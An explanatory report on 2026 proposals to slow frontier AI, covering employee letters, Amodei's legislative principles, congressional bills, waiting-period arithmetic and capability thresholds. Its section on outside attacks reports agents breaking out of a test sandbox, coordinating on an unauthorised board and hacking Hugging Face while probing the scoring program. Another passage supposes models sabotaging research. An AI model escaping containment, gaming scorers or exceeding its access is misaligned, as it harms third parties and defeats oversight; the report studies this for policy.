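# Government-Backed Pacing of Frontier AI Development and Who Would Write the Rules

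## What is being asked for, and why now

Government-backed pacing of frontier AI is the idea that governments should help the companies building the most capable AI systems limit how fast those systems improve, or at least make sure such a limit is possible. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train these models and are known as frontier developers or labs. In 2026, their staff and some of their chief executives began asking governments to help them slow down.

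Most of them had automated AI research in mind, which is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produce new AI systems. Much of this is software work, such as writing code, running experiments and analysing the results. AI systems already do part of it, with people still in control, as Business Standard explained in its coverage of the debate. A model could help build a better one, which would then be more useful for building its successor. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement, or "full" recursive self-improvement if it runs without human involvement. The main worry is that each round could arrive sooner than the last, while the people who test and secure the models would need about as long as before.

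Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance while development continues. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that companies would take enough time to align their models (make them behave as intended) and safeguard them, and that outside evaluators would confirm they had done so. He wrote that pacing does not mean halting training. A pause halts specified development for a set time or until certain conditions are met, while a permanent ban has no end point.

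An American bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced AI systems until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence has set safety rules. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The summary described in MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) sets a lower threshold, counting any system that matches people across a broad range of tasks or that someone could easily modify to do so. The difference matters because the second definition might cover systems that companies hope to sell quite soon.

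Amodei wants neither the pause nor the ban. In a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, that the benefits of AI are large, and that developers can build it safely.

### The July letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier developers published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that nobody can easily predict the resulting speed-up. They warned that capabilities might soon grow too fast for people to keep up, putting at risk "our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They argued that industry, government and society may therefore need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages each company and country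 from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist.

The signatories want Washington to back work between countries on the technology and the rules that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

The letter's signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Stan (2026) stressed this in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* on the day of publication. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thought this restraint explained much of the letter's success, because people could sign it while believing that the moment to intervene had not come, or might never come. Dean Ball of OpenAI signed on roughly those terms. He said that he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for one. The signatories also left open what the tools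 should be.

The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch on 28 July, by Stan's count. On 29 July, its website showed 1,171 and Mowshowitz gave 1,224. The number later reached 1,386. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies.

Support was uneven across companies, though. In a first-evening tally reproduced by Zvi Mowshowitz, 546 signatures came from Anthropic (9.8 per cent of employees), 350 from OpenAI (3.3 per cent) and 199 from Google and its DeepMind unit (1.9 per cent). The percentages are based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. Mowshowitz also noted the absence of xAI. The letter is therefore good evidence of what many senior researchers think, but weaker evidence about the workforce as a whole, most of whom did not sign.

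### Why companies find it hard to slow alone

The signatories want governments involved because of a coordination problem. Suppose two companies, A and B, can each slow down or race. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, with A's listed first in each cell.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both companies prefer the top-left cell, where both slow down, because they keep their relative positions and gain time for safety work. Slowing alone is the worst result for either, because the cautious company loses customers and influence and its rival builds the dangerous system anyway.

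Suppose A thinks B will slow with probability *p*. Slowing is then worth 3*p* to A and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*, so slowing is better only if *p* is above one half. Two companies that would both prefer to slow can therefore keep racing because neither trusts the other enough.

Game theorists call this an assurance game, and reliable information about the rival can solve it. In a harsher version, the prisoner's dilemma, racing against a rival who has slowed yields 4 instead of 2, because the winner takes the market. Racing is then the better choice whatever B does (4 against 3 if B slows, 1 against 0 if B races), so a clear view into B's data centres no longer helps. Somebody has to change the payoffs, and in this example any penalty for racing greater than 1 would be enough.

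Which version is closer to the truth matters for policy, because inspection might be enough in the first but the second needs enforcement. OpenAI's account of its own position sounds like the first. In its essay of 30 November 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*, the company complained of making major safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, was gloomier, writing in his comment on the July letter that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

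Companies do sometimes slow down alone, even when it hurts them competitively. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called "a real competitive cost". Anthropic also held back its next model, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei put the delay at six weeks or more, in a post that appears in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). It is much less clear that any company would hold back alone for the extra "year or two" that Amodei hopes to gain.

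The problem gets worse with more rivals. If a single holdout is enough to break the agreement, and A is 90 per cent sure that each of seven rivals will slow, independently of the others, the chance that all seven slow is only about 48 per cent, just below the 50 per cent that A needs in the first table. Some of the rivals are also in other countries, where an American law would not apply.

### The main calls of 2026

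| Date | Who | What they called for |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Employees of frontier developers | US support for an international effort to build pacing tools |
| 12 September | Amodei, Anthropic | A slower pace now, with evaluators inside companies and coordination between companies and states |
| 23 September | Sanders and Casar | A permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI |
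| 30 November | Amodei, Anthropic | Legislation on five principles, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement |
| 30 November | OpenAI | Shared standards that limit how far superintelligence exceeds people |
| 30 November | Andy Burnham, British prime minister | An international compact on AI safety through the G20 |
| During 2026 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | An industry body for frontier AI |

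(MeriTalk dates the introduction of the Sanders and Casar bill to 3 September; the Los Angeles Times has its sponsors unveiling it on the 23rd.)

The company leaders' demands hardened between July and November. In July Amodei signed a request for the option of slowing; by September he was writing that "we must slow the pace", and by late November he wanted legislation. He had thought little of the idea when others proposed it in 2023. He objected then that nobody could say what to do with the extra time, because the models were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone much, so researchers could learn little from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He now considers current models a rich source of evidence about how AI goes wrong. This is a reasonable argument for slowing later rather than earlier, but it depends on the developers spending the time on safety research.

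Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems to have changed his position as well. He wrote the November essay with its president, Greg Brockman, and admitted in a post that limits on superintelligence were "not a natural position for me to be excited about", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

Britain's call is broader and vaguer. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check the developers' work, and AI serves the public good. None of them limits the speed of development. Burnham hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on this basis during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

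The government that the July signatories addressed has shown little interest in pacing AI development. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported the remark alongside the two lawmakers' proposal.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Amodei gives two reasons for acting now, and others who call for pacing cite one or both. The first is that AI plays a growing part in AI research. In September he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI.

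The AI Security Institute (2026), Britain's government testing body, shares some of this concern. In a letter of 29 November, it warned Burnham about the growing use of AI to build AI, and said the prospect of self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). The institute believed that capabilities could outrun oversight on the current course, but said it was "highly uncertain".

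The figures behind the concern come largely from the companies. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, relayed two of them from the institute's letter. The first is that OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. This measures how heavily OpenAI uses the agents but gives little indication of what they discover. The second is that AI led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development. Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development gave that share for August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The rise is steep, but people still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

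AI's share of the work is also different from the gain in speed. If the 26 per cent were a share of working time and AI finished its part instantly, a 100-day project would still take 74 days, making it about 1.35 times as fast. Research would double in speed only once AI's share reached half. The true effect could be larger, since AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, since AI's part takes time and people have to check it.

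This may be why the stronger sign, a sustained doubling in the speed of research, had not been found by September 2026. Anthropic addressed the question that month in the system card (the technical and safety report that accompanies a release) for Claude Opus 5.5. The result seems to conflict with its chief executive's "drastically faster", but both can be true if the speed-up is smaller than a doubling or too recent to count as sustained. The evidence supports the view that AI's contribution is accelerating. A runaway loop is so far only a forecast, and the July signatories claimed only that it was a risk.

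### The attacks on outside systems

The second reason is a series of incidents in which AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, attacked systems without being told to. In the most serious, on 11–13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke out of their isolated environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

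OpenAI later acknowledged that the system had also reached four other services, according to MeriTalk. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company after a test set-up error gave it internet access.

Amodei concedes that the Hugging Face attack hurt no one and did minimal economic damage. But he worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm that behaves similarly but is more capable could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

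Several of these cases can be read as failures of containment, which a company can fix by isolating its tests better, without any government involvement. But isolation failed at more than one company within a few months, and poor isolation does not explain why hundreds of agents joined an attack that lay outside their task. The incidents make a strong case for outside checks and for some delay while developers repair what went wrong. They are weaker evidence on how long a slowdown should last, or whether it should cover companies whose models have done nothing similar.

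### Who would write the rules

Those calling for pacing disagree most clearly about who should be in charge. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* described this as the central difference between the two company essays of 30 November, since OpenAI would rely on an agreement between labs while Anthropic would rely on the law. OpenAI also proposes to base the thresholds partly on a measure that it calculates for its own models. Business Standard noted that some signatories of the July letter warned against a future system that favours a few large companies over smaller ones.

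When Sanders presented the bill, he said, "We cannot let a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules." He and Casar would give the job to their new department, with an advisory board of AI experts. But many of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies that build them, and a public agency would need their knowledge too. If governments take up the request for a brake, they will have to decide who writes the rules for using it.

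## How a law to slow frontier development would work

On 30 November 2026, Amodei published five principles for a pacing law, the most detailed plan that any head of a frontier lab has offered. He called them "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation", so Congress would still have to write most of the definitions. To see how the principles would work, suppose they have become American law and a lab wants to train a new frontier model, M.

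### Permission to train and release

Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that a lab would have to complete a risk assessment each time it began training a frontier model or deployed one internally. This goes further than Anthropic's earlier requests, which concerned models on sale. A model could be writing code and running experiments inside the lab for months before any customer sees it. The lab would also have to disclose serious incidents and share the sensitive details with independent evaluators or regulators.

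An assessment before training is a forecast, because M does not exist yet and the lab can only extrapolate from earlier models. Someone then has to judge whether the forecast is good enough. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) supports independent audits of these reports, but asked who would audit them and who would decide what they must contain. He doubted that anyone could specify a report that a determined company would find hard to game. His example was Anthropic, which wrote one framework to comply with SB 53, California's transparency law, and kept its own scaling policy alongside it.

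Next, a government agency or an organisation it licenses would test M for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. If M presented an unacceptable risk to the public, the government could stop the lab from training it, selling it or using it internally. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for these decisions. The law would have to specify which official decides, how much evidence is enough and where the lab can appeal.

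Some critics distrust the officials who would control AI more than the AI itself. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the people who would hold the kill switch. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's essay, quoted him approvingly. The complaint is a little unfair, since the administrative process is meant to restrain officials, but so far that process has only been named, not described.

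A law's deadlines could matter as much as the powers it gives a regulator. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a different framework, which would require tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. CAISI could not block a release, and a company could go ahead with one if the tests ran past a deadline. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to finish the tests in time.

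Amodei's proposed law would add the missing power to block, but it would still need a rule for tests that are unfinished at the deadline. If M can go ahead once the deadline passes, an understaffed agency will let it through unexamined. If M has to wait, the staff shortage will cause an open-ended pause that Congress never voted for.

Meanwhile, embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with roughly the same access as an employee, would check the lab's safety practices.

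### The aviation model of June

Amodei had outlined a narrower law in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June. He modelled it on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has to certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly passengers in it. Frontier models would go through technical tests, and the government could block or reverse the release of any that failed.

The June plan's rules would apply above a compute threshold, measured by the number of computing operations used in training. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants FAA-style testing for frontier AI releases* put the threshold at 10²⁵ operations and said the plan would also cover developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. A qualified third party, either a government agency or one of several private bodies authorised and inspected by the government, would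 test for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Quartz (2026) reported that companies would also publish summaries of their results, and that fines tied to their global revenue would rise with repeated violations.

For M, the main difference is when the government can step in. In June, Amodei wanted the government to have the power to "block or deter" deployment, but only for the four risks. By November he wanted that power to cover training and internal use as well. The aircraft comparison helps explain the change, because an unfinished aircraft in a hangar endangers few people, while a model can do damage from inside the lab. The July attack on Hugging Face came out of a company's own test, so a check at deployment would not have caught it. Amodei had allowed for this in June, when he wrote that AI might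 come to look less like aircraft and more like weaponisable nuclear material.

In October, Politico obtained a third document, a confidential legislative draft from Anthropic. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, the draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Suppose the tests suggest that M could help criminals steal $300 million from small banks. An agency could plausibly call that an unacceptable risk and block M under the November wording, but it would have to allow M under the October draft.

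Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the legal research group LawAI, thinks we can learn more about Anthropic from the draft bill than from the essay. He wrote on X that the company had so far supported only one federal bill, and that this bill did none of the sensible things in the essay. Common Dreams described the bill as an industry draft from October that would let the government block models only when they posed imminent catastrophic harm. Bullock suggests a good test, which is for somebody to write the bill that the essay describes and for Anthropic to then say publicly whether it supports it.

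### The waiting period

If M passes its tests, the lab can sell it, but under the fourth principle it cannot yet use M to build M's successor. Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a model with "significantly greater capabilities" can help improve future frontier models. According to Freedom Bunker, a qualified agency could extend the wait. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* quotes Amodei comparing the wait to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor to keep the chain reaction from running away.

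Anthropic has adopted a shorter version. Its staff must wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on future models, though safety work is exempt. The company may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

A 90-day wait delays the successor by less than 90 days, because researchers keep working with the older model in the meantime. The delay depends on how much better M is at research. Suppose the successor would take *R* days of work without AI, and that, compared with that pace, the older model speeds up research by a factor of *u* and M by a factor of *v*.

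With no waiting period, the lab finishes in *R*/*v* days. With a wait of *W* days, it gets through *uW* days' worth of work during the wait and does the rest at the faster speed, so it needs *W* + (*R* − *uW*)/*v* days in total. The difference between the two is the delay:

delay = *W*(1 − *u*/*v*)

The values of *u* and *v* below are invented for illustration.

| Length of wait | Delay if M is a modest step (*u* = 1.5, *v* = 2) | Delay if M is a large step (*u* = 2, *v* = 10) |
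|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3.5 days | 11.2 days |
| 60 days | 15 days | 48 days |
| 90 days | 22.5 days | 72 days |

If a successor needs 360 days of unaided work, a 90-day wait stretches the project from 180 days to 202.5 in the modest case, an increase of 12.5%. In the large case, the project goes from 36 days to 108, three times as long. A fixed wait therefore has little effect on ordinary progress but greatly slows a sudden jump, which is roughly what a pacing law should do.

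The formula holds only if the lab cannot finish the successor with the older model before the wait ends. If it can, the delay is smaller. The formula also requires both speed-ups to be constant and all the work to be research that AI can accelerate. In practice, a lab could spend the wait on jobs that M would not have sped up, such as installing chips, and might then lose almost no time.

The real values of *u* and *v* are uncertain. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That finding is newer than the September system card in which Anthropic reported no sustained doubling, and it comes from outside the company. Freedom Bunker added that METR was comparing the present with March 2024 to October 2025, that it credited AI research with perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up, and that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR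 considered most informative.

On those figures, *u* would be about 1.8 relative to the earlier period. If the next model raised it to 2.2, a 90-day wait would delay the successor by only about 16 days. For now, the main benefit of the wait would be giving people 60 to 90 days to study M before it helped to build anything.

The rule would also need careful drafting. A lab could avoid triggering the wait by releasing a series of small improvements, none of them "significantly greater" than the last. Inspectors would have to distinguish capabilities research from everything else the lab's staff do with M. If safety work is exempt, as it is at Anthropic, some of it will also make the next model more capable. For example, a method for getting a model to follow instructions more reliably makes the model both safer and more useful to customers.

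### Conditions for the next step

The fifth principle applies when the successor becomes more capable than M. Regulators could block the training or deployment of a model above certain capability thresholds if its safeguards had not improved to match, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. For example, if the successor could break into well-defended networks without human help, the lab might first have to show that it could detect such attempts and that thieves could not steal the model. This is the part of the law that could stop development. Whether it does depends on where regulators set the thresholds and how well they can measure a model's capabilities.

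Critics who want stricter limits doubt that these measures would do much. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the safety non-profit CivAI, called the proposed waiting periods "too fast" and said that nothing in the essay would prevent a dramatic acceleration. The arithmetic partly supports him. In the large-step example, the 90-day wait reduces the acceleration but does not prevent it, because the lab still does 360 days' work in 108 days, compared with the 180 days it would have needed without M.

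Amodei's defenders could answer that the wait was never meant to be the only safeguard, since an agency can lengthen it and the fifth principle lets regulators refuse the next step altogether. But regulators would need to know when to refuse, and Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, argue that neither scientists nor officials can reliably tell how dangerous a model will turn out to be. They argue that judging models case by case could therefore leave companies continuing dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval".

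This is a serious problem for the tests and the safety conditions, but a much smaller one for the waiting period, which applies whether or not anyone has predicted the danger correctly. It also makes it important who bears the burden of proof. The November wording lets the government block M if it presents an unacceptable risk, which seems to require officials to prove the danger. In aviation, the manufacturer has to show that an aircraft meets the standard before it can enter service. If nobody can tell whether M is dangerous, the November wording would let it through, while a rule like aviation's would hold it back.

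### Simpler brakes

The AI Futures Project's own list of options relies less on judging individual models. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues published it in August in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), after working on it for what they said was most of a week. They call the ideas tentative but think the US government could impose some form of pacing today with almost no preparation.

Their simplest option, which they see as a stopgap, is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power for inference (running finished models) for outside customers.

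The next option would ration computing power. A company might have to spend at least 70 per cent of it on serving customers and at least 25 per cent on safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for everything else. The company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. Few companies want to give useful capability research to their rivals, so auditors would not have to decide what counts as safety research. A training run that would take one month on all of a company's chips would take about 20 months on 5 per cent of them, assuming that training time is inversely proportional to the number of chips. The government would keep measuring capabilities and adjust the shares accordingly.

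Instead of rationing, the law could let companies use a model for AI research only some months after it finished training, perhaps nine. This is a much longer version of Amodei's wait. By the same formula, a lag of 270 days would delay the successor by about 68 days in the modest case and 216 in the large one, as long as the work took longer than the lag. Lifland and colleagues' second reason for wanting the lag is that a sufficiently capable model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its own goals, and the lag would postpone its chance to do so.

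If officials could run it well, the group would prefer a ceiling on risk, such as less than 1 per cent existential risk (risk to humanity's survival or long-term future) per month. Independent assessors would estimate each company's risk. This limit is looser than it sounds, because a 1 per cent risk every month adds up to about 11 per cent over a year. The advantage of a ceiling is that a company could go faster by making its systems safer. But the estimates would be subjective, and the group admits that this makes the system more vulnerable to incompetent or malicious governments. Counting chips is a cruder method, but its results are much harder to dispute.

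### The bills in Congress

Lawmakers have produced several brakes of their own, and they differ mostly in what sets them off.

| Proposal | What sets it off | What the government could do | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Certain emergencies | Order a company to shut down a model | New bill in July 2026 |
| Senate negotiators' draft | An unsafe model | Block the model | Under negotiation in September 2026 |
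| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Work on superintelligence or other advanced AI | Ban the first permanently and pause the second until federal rules exist | Introduced in September 2026 |

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, is the sponsor of the bipartisan Kill Switch bill. The Department of Homeland Security would give the shutdown order, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). This power would be useful if M were already attacking other computers, but it would not slow work on M's successor. It would also be of little help once someone had copied M to machines outside the company's control.

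The Senate draft is closer to Amodei's second principle. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would combine the power to block models with a duty of care, a legal obligation on AI companies to take reasonable steps to avoid harm.

The Sanders and Casar bill would stop M much earlier. If M counted as superintelligent under the bill's definition, the lab could not lawfully build it, however good its safeguards were. Sanders said that when you are heading for a cliff, "you hit the brakes" rather than ease off the accelerator. If Westover and Sheffield are right that nobody can certify a very capable model as safe, the case for a ban is strong, because a ban doesn't depend on certification. But somebody would still have to decide which models are superintelligent, and the two published definitions differ on which models qualify.

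None of these proposals would easily become law. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and a spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, said AI would be a top priority. But Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything Congress passed, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful because she thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of doing nothing and may now cooperate.

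### State laws and lawsuits

Any federal law would also have to settle whether it preempts, or overrides, existing state laws on the same matter. California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws for AI developers, with Anthropic's support. The Senate draft would preempt state AI laws. Amodei wants the federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas.

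Supporters of preemption can reasonably argue that a model is the same product in every state, and that one national rule is cheaper to follow than 50. Under a pacing law, the strictest state could also set the speed for everyone. If Congress required a 60-day wait and California required 120 days, a lab in San Francisco would have to wait 120. This is why a federal floor, which allows stricter state laws, appeals to people who think the federal law will be too weak. A ceiling would be much riskier, because a weak federal law would also override the stronger state laws that might have made up for it.

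As a compromise, Mowshowitz would accept preemption on ordinary matters such as content labels, deepfakes and child safety. On frontier safety, he would accept it only for the specific things that the federal law already covers. Anthropic's position is less clear, since the October draft that its lobbyists promoted would have preempted certain state laws.

The argument over liability is about what happens if M passes every test and still causes harm. Under ordinary tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, a court would ask whether the lab had taken reasonable care. Companies often want a safe harbour, a rule that protects them from such claims if they have followed the regulations. Amodei writes instead that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability, and that courts should apportion responsibility according to fault.

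One practical reason to agree with him is that regulators will write their tests for the dangers they know about, and a lab with a safe harbour would have little financial reason to look for others. But lawsuits cannot replace regulation either, because they come after the damage, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company could pay.

### The objection that China would take the lead

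An American law would bind only American labs. President Trump has cited the risk of China catching up to argue for lighter rules, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) noted. Many opponents of pacing consider this argument decisive.

In his November essay, Amodei wrote that American frontier labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker. As a rough guide, a 22.5-day delay under the waiting-period formula would shorten that lead only slightly. A 72-day delay for each generation of models would use up a six-month lead within three generations if Chinese labs continued exactly as before.

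Lifland and colleagues do not think Chinese companies would carry on as before if American labs slowed down, because there would be less to copy or steal. Chinese companies learn from American models by distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and they could also steal American algorithms or the models themselves. Mowshowitz adds that the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially if China had to advance the frontier by itself.

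How far this holds depends on how much of China's progress is borrowed. Freedom Bunker reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November, was only 0.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index. That shows how quickly a Chinese lab can match a released American model, but not whether it could have got there first, which is what would matter if the Americans held back.

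Amodei wants to slow China down at the same time by stopping shipments of chips and chip-making equipment, cutting off Chinese access to foreign data centres over the internet, protecting American models from theft and cracking down on distillation. He has asked Congress to pass the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, which cover chips and equipment, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). But chips already in China will keep running, and The National reported fears that Nvidia's most advanced products had reached Beijing despite the existing controls. A domestic law could therefore slow American developers before the new controls slowed Chinese ones.

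This is a good argument for passing the two together, and perhaps for starting with a short wait. Public defences would also help. Anthropic's June framework included investment in making biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from, which protects people whichever country the model came from.

LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* concludes that any practical plan for pacing needs a China policy, whether that means holding back Chinese development, making a deal with Beijing, or both. Amodei proposes both. If the American lead is as short as he believes, a domestic law could slow American labs for a few months while the two governments negotiate, but it could not safely hold them back for years without a deal.

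## How dangerous capability thresholds are defined and measured

Nearly every measure described so far for slowing AI development needs a way to determine when it applies. Amodei's waiting period applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", his fifth principle refers to capability thresholds, and a ban on superintelligence needs some way of recognising it. If lawmakers set the threshold in the wrong place, a dangerous model could fall below it while regulators spend their time on harmless ones.

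*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written by a group of academics at the governor's request, defines a threshold as a simple rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and puts extra scrutiny on whoever exceeds it. The report recommends starting from the purpose of the rule. For example, a law meant to spare start-ups can base its threshold on company size, while a law against misuse should base it on what models can do.

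The paper also asks when a lab can find out whether a rule applies, whether people agree on how to measure the quantity the rule uses, and whether outsiders can check the result. Timing matters because a lab cannot follow rules about a model's training data if it learns only after release that they applied. The paper cites New York's experience with an earlier AI rule as a warning that many companies may never comply if they alone decide whether a rule covers them.

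| Trigger | When the answer is available | Can outsiders check it? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Yes, if they can monitor the data centres | Efficient models, and gains made after training |
| Company size | At any time | Mostly, from accounts and staff numbers | Small companies with powerful models |
| Tested dangerous capability | Once there is a model to test | Yes, with access to the model | Dangers that nobody tested for |
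| Share of AI research automated | While the lab is using the model | Only with access to the lab's records | Which part of the research the AI does |

### Training compute

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk at 10²⁵ training operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, used a threshold of 10²⁶. A lab with 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach the European threshold in about 29 days and the American one in about 290.

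A lab can work out how much compute training a model will take before it starts, using fairly standard methods, and the data centre's operator may be able to confirm the figure. This is why lawmakers have used compute more than any other measure.

Compute thresholds are flawed because they measure the computation used to train a model rather than its capability. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses an estimate that better algorithms make each operation about 2.8 times as effective every year. At that rate, in about 2.2 years a lab could use 10²⁵ operations to match a model trained today with 10²⁶. Increasingly capable models would therefore fall below a fixed threshold. Chips also become cheaper, so more companies can afford to cross the threshold with models that are no longer remarkable.

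Bommasani and colleagues add that compute does not measure how widely people use a model, and that labs are moving some of their computing from training models to running them, which a training threshold does not count. It is also unclear whether, if M was distilled from a larger model by learning from its outputs, the larger model's training should count towards M's total.

They conclude that compute works best as a simple first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. The EU law already allows this approach. Its regulator can also consider test results, energy use and the number of users, among other factors, and a scientific panel can raise an alert about a model that falls below every numerical threshold.

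### Company size

Rules based on staff numbers or revenue are easy to apply and spare small firms the paperwork. But The California Report on Frontier AI Policy advises against general size thresholds for frontier AI. They could miss a company like DeepSeek, a fairly small Chinese firm that built highly influential models, and cover a huge manufacturer that was only trying out AI.

Lawmakers could base the threshold on a model's training cost instead of its developer's size. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, set its threshold at $100 million. A cost threshold has the same weakness as a compute threshold. Gundlach and colleagues use growth rates of 2.8-fold a year for algorithmic efficiency and 1.4-fold a year for the computing each dollar buys. At those rates, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $26 million to train a year from now.

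Anthropic's June plan applied only to developers that exceeded a compute threshold and at least one of two financial thresholds, for AI revenue or research spending, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. If a start-up with $50 million in revenue and a $200 million research budget trained M, it would fall below both financial thresholds and be exempt, however dangerous M was. Anthropic proposed reviewing the criteria at least once a year and eventually switching to capability thresholds, because it expected dangerous models to need less and less compute.

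### Dangerous capabilities in the companies' frameworks

Testing what M can do is more direct. Frontier labs already do this under their safety frameworks, which tie certain capabilities to certain safeguards. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, tracks three areas and sets High and Critical levels within them. The OpenAI wording below describes the areas, not the levels.

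| Danger | Company | Operative words | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | Anthropic | "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds | How much help is significant |
| Novel biological or chemical weapons | Anthropic | "functionally substitute for" scarce expertise | Whether a team would otherwise have needed a leading specialist |
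| Biological or chemical weapons | OpenAI | "reduce barriers" to making and using them | How far the barriers have to fall |
| Cyberattack | OpenAI | "scaled cyberattacks and vulnerability exploitation" | How much of the scale is due to the model |
| Automated AI research | Anthropic | "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress | How fast progress would have been without AI |
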